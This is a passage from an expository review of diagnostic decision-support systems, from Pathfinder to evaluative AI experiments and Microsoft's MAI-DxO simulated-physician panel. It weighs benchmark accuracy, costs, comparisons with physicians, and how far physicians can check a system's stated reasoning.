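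The result also depends on how often the program was wrong. Suppose everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the correct price instead, and people would rely on a more accurate program just as much. If the program were right half the time, as in the experiment, the hypothesis-driven group would get 61 percent of the houses right and the recommendation group 54 percent. If it were right 90 percent of the time, the recommendation group would do better, by 77 percent to 73. The two groups would do equally well if the program were right about 76 percent of the time. A hospital choosing between the two displays would need to know how accurate its program is on the cases that physicians find hard.

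In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained their answers. People with the hypothesis-driven display used the program's evidence more than the other two groups, and some noticed when the evidence for two prices was about equal. Relying on the evidence also made them vulnerable when it was misleading. For one house, every feature favoured a medium price, and everyone with this display chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

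The weights can also add up to the wrong total, because each one compares a price with the other two combined. The same error can occur with groups of diseases. Some participants compared the amounts of positive and negative evidence for each price, so the error could affect their decisions.

The experiment can't settle whether evaluative AI helps physicians. Le and colleagues warn that experts probably use such tools differently. They cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the program's advice were less likely to use that advice, even though the program was more accurate. Participants also had all six features from the start, so the experiment tested how people weigh evidence, not how they decide what to look for next, the choice that confused Pathfinder's users.

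### Later tests of evaluative AI

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), by a second group, reports that the approach did not improve decisions in its experiment, and contrasts this with Le and colleagues' finding. The benefit is therefore uncertain even for laypeople.

Accuracy may also be too crude a measure. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported their answer. One group had no AI help. The other four had, respectively, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with the chance to explore other interpretations, and the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers separately measured how well people could detect the theme and how readily they reported it.

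Suppose two physicians each examine 50 patients with cancer and 50 without. The first finds 40 of the cancers and raises 20 false alarms, while the second finds 30 and raises 10. Both are right about 70 of the 100 patients, but the first misses 10 cancers and the second misses 20. A display that moved physicians from the first pattern to the second would not change their accuracy, but it could seriously harm patients.

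Another 2026 study, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, applies evaluative AI to reporting illegal content online. It compares forms of assistance both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, a comparison the anaesthesia experiment with INSITE could not make.

In medicine, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that displays evidence for and against several skin-cancer diagnoses. The program finds "concepts" in the image, which are visual features that a person can recognise, and calculates evidence weights for them. Pathfinder relied on the pathologist to report such features, and its 1997 trial suggested that many of the remaining errors began with those reports. A program that detects the features itself might avoid some of these errors, but a physician would have to check its observations as well as its reasoning.

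### A panel of simulated physicians

Pathfinder's influence is easier to document in programs that choose questions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), whose last author is Horvitz, cites the 1984 paper on Pathfinder's diagnostic strategies, the 1992 account of the project, and the 1968 program by Gorry and Barnett. It describes these programs as expert-level forerunners that never spread widely because builders had to collect so many probabilities from experts. It does not cite the 1986 paper on problem-solving hierarchies, so its citations document an influence on sequential diagnosis but not on explaining questions through disease groups.

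The system, MAI-DxO, gets its medical knowledge from a general language model. That one model plays five physicians:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and revises it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that should best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
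- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks the names of the tests and the consistency of the reasoning.

After a debate, the panel gives a diagnosis if it is certain enough. Otherwise, it asks the patient questions or orders tests, then debates again with the new findings. Pathfinder followed the same hypothetico-deductive cycle, except that the model can propose any disease and request any test.

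Ben-Bassat and Teeni's experiments suggest that working with only three diseases at a time need not seriously handicap a system that keeps reconsidering which three. But their program calculated the disease probabilities, while MAI-DxO relies on the language model to detect when a disease outside the top three has become likely.

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each case began with a two- or three-sentence summary. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case and revealed a finding only in reply to a specific request. A third model judged the final diagnosis. The researchers charged $300 for each visit, which could include several questions, and took test prices from a US health system's price list.

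| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, on the 56 newest cases | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Much of the accuracy came from the underlying model. Without the panel, o3 was 29 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o. The panel added an average of 11 points across the models tested. For o3, using the panel without a budget did not raise accuracy significantly, but it cut the cost by 40 percent.

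Some of the saving came from better questions. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 took an antibiotic to be the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. Its workup cost $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test. Its workup cost $795.

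Requesting items one at a time instead of in batches also reduced the panel's average cost on the 56 newest cases from $5,084 to $3,991, with the same accuracy of 83.9 percent. A plausible reason is that one result can make the next test unnecessary. Pathologists could use Pathfinder's recommendations in the same way, although a batch may be worth the extra money for a patient who has to return for every test.

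### The comparison with physicians

The 21 physicians in the 2025 study, 17 in primary care and 4 hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They could ask questions and order tests without limit, but they couldn't use search engines, language models or other outside resources. The researchers imposed this rule because the original cases and their answers were online. It also meant that physicians couldn't consult books or colleagues, as they normally would about a difficult case. The best physician got 41 percent of the cases right.

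MAI-DxO's most direct successor is an updated version, which the same researchers described in *Science* in October 2026. The project's website, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, adds cases from hospital records to the journal's cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new figures:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
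|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency department cases, which were more typical, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. The Reuters article *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the references for the complex cases as textbooks and the internet.

If the physicians with and without references were comparable, the ban on outside resources accounts for 14 of the 61 percentage points between MAI-DxO and the unaided physicians. The remaining 47-point gap is large, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and specialists or teams usually handle cases like those in the journal.

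The evaluations were also simulations, and the gatekeeper may have made them clearer than real practice. When the system requested a test that the published case didn't mention, the gatekeeper, which had access to the correct diagnosis, generated a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis, but this doesn't establish that generated results are as ambiguous or as often misleading as real ones.

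Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the journal's patients was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study should give better evidence of the system's accuracy, but physicians who use it will also need to know whether its stated reasons help them catch its mistakes.

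### What a physician can check

MAI-DxO and Pathfinder follow a similar cycle but do different things at each step:

| | Pathfinder | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases compared | every disease still possible on a fixed list of about 60 | the three that the model considers most likely |
| Probabilities | Bayes's theorem, applied to an expert's estimates | the model's own estimates, in writing |
| Choice of the next step | the feature with the best calculated score | the tests that the model judges most useful |
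| Costs | the observation and, in later versions, the harm of a wrong diagnosis | visits and tests, in dollars |
| Reason to stop | no observation is worth its cost | the panel is certain enough |
| Justification | a bar for each possible answer | a few written sentences |

Dr. Hypothesis is prompted to update probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the model has no stored table of how often each disease produces each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser is likewise prompted to choose the most discriminating tests but has no formula for finding them.

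Nori and colleagues give an example of what the panel offers instead. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. After three rounds of questions, the panel listed IgG4-related disease (an inflammatory condition), Erdheim–Chester disease (a rare disorder of immune cells) and lymphoma, in that order. It called the blood level of IgG4, a type of antibody, the "decisive test", because a marked rise would strongly support the first disease and the test was cheap. When the level came back normal, the panel moved IgG4-related disease to third place and ordered a biopsy, naming the cells that would prove Erdheim–Chester disease.

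These reasons are easier to read than a bar graph, and they contain medical detail that Pathfinder's database lacked. A physician can look up whether the antibody and the cells mean what the panel says they do. But the panel explained only what a high level would mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level is high in half of patients with IgG4-related disease and in 5 percent of patients with the other two. A high result would multiply the odds of the disease by ten, while a normal one would only cut them roughly in half. Pathfinder's graph would have had a long bar for "high" and a short one for "normal", showing the physician that a high result would be much stronger evidence than a normal one.

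The panel's summary also ranked the diseases without giving their probabilities. With those probabilities, a physician could check each revision even though the model had not calculated it. If the panel changed its estimates from 0.6 for disease A and 0.3 for disease B to 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, the odds of B relative to A would rise fourfold. The new finding would therefore have to be four times as common in B as in A, a figure the physician could compare with published research.

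Experiments on other language models have shown that a written reason, even a sound one, may not be what produced the model's choice. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and credit the panel's success to its list of hypotheses and its search for contrary evidence. They didn't alter the list to see whether the panel would then choose different tests.

The differential may also be the weakest part of what a physician sees. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, who found that language models were highly accurate at final diagnoses but worse at producing differentials. MAI-DxO is scored only on its final diagnosis, so a system could do well on this test while showing physicians a poor differential.

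### Other systems from 2026

Several newer systems follow the same cycle, but their builders disagree about how much freedom to give the language model. *CDPR* (2026) prompts the model to keep a short differential and choose the single examination that best separates the diseases on it. It then uses a second prompt to match the model's request to an examination in the patient's record.

*GraphDx* (2026) adds a graph of medical knowledge to the language model and compares this design mainly with MAI-DxO, testing both with three models. It excludes several systems that can choose only from a fixed list of symptoms and tests, because they could not take part in an open conversation. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026), by contrast, has its model choose from a fixed hierarchy of kinds of evidence, arguing that free-form requests like MAI-DxO's are harder for clinicians to audit.

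Pathfinder's history supports the objection, because its specialists disagreed about terms such as "rare" until they defined them. When a program's requests come from a fixed list of defined terms, a physician can check each one against a known meaning. But the program can't request information about anything its builders left out, such as hand sanitizer.

These systems used different cases and models, so their scores don't establish which is best. A fair test of how well a system chooses questions would also have to separate that skill from its medical knowledge. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) compares its method with a model that receives all the evidence at once and with models that receive fixed sets of tests. If a system that chooses its own tests does no better than one given a standard set at the same cost, its choices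 haven't improved the diagnosis, even if it explains them well.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) offers a more realistic test, using records of real patients who came to an emergency department with chest pain. The system starts with what was known on arrival, orders one test or examination at a time at a fixed price, and decides when to stop. The researchers report a dangerous-miss rate as well as accuracy and cost. MAI-DxO's test had counted all wrong diagnoses equally, although Pathfinder's utilities had distinguished serious mistakes from minor ones.

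### Disease groups in current systems

Language models can move from broad categories to particular diseases without a hierarchy. In the opening example of Nori and colleagues' paper, the questions become more specific until the problem looks like a malignancy, and then imaging and a biopsy identify the disease. A pathologist using Pathfinder's first tree would have taken the same step from "all diseases" to "malignant". But nobody gave MAI-DxO a tree, so a physician can't tell from its design which distinction it will try to settle next.

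Its short differential also makes groups hard to use. If the three leading diseases are all benign and have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of a malignant disease could be anything from zero to 0.4, depending on the diseases the list leaves out. Pathfinder avoided this problem by keeping a probability for every disease still under consideration.

The researchers scored MAI-DxO's diagnoses out of five and counted anything below four as wrong. A diagnosis in the correct general category with a major error about the cause or site gets three points, so it counts as wrong. This makes sense for a final diagnosis, since such an error would change the patient's care. But readers can't tell from the published scores whether the system identifies the general category early, when a physician might most want to know it.

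ActiveMedAgent's hierarchy sorts evidence rather than diseases, so it could help a physician follow which kind of information the program requests, but it would not explain which diseases that information would distinguish. PathFinder, a 2025 system for reading tissue slides, is a different program from the PathFinder built at Stanford and USC.

Neither Le and colleagues nor Nori and colleagues tested explanations based on disease groups, so their results don't support the 1986 method. A current system could try the method by having the language model estimate a probability for each disease on a full list. Ordinary software would then add up the probabilities by group and calculate which test best separates the groups. The physician could check the calculation, though the probabilities would still come from the model. It would be much easier to ask the model to add a sentence about benign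 and malignant disease after it has chosen a test, but the sentence might have little to do with the choice.
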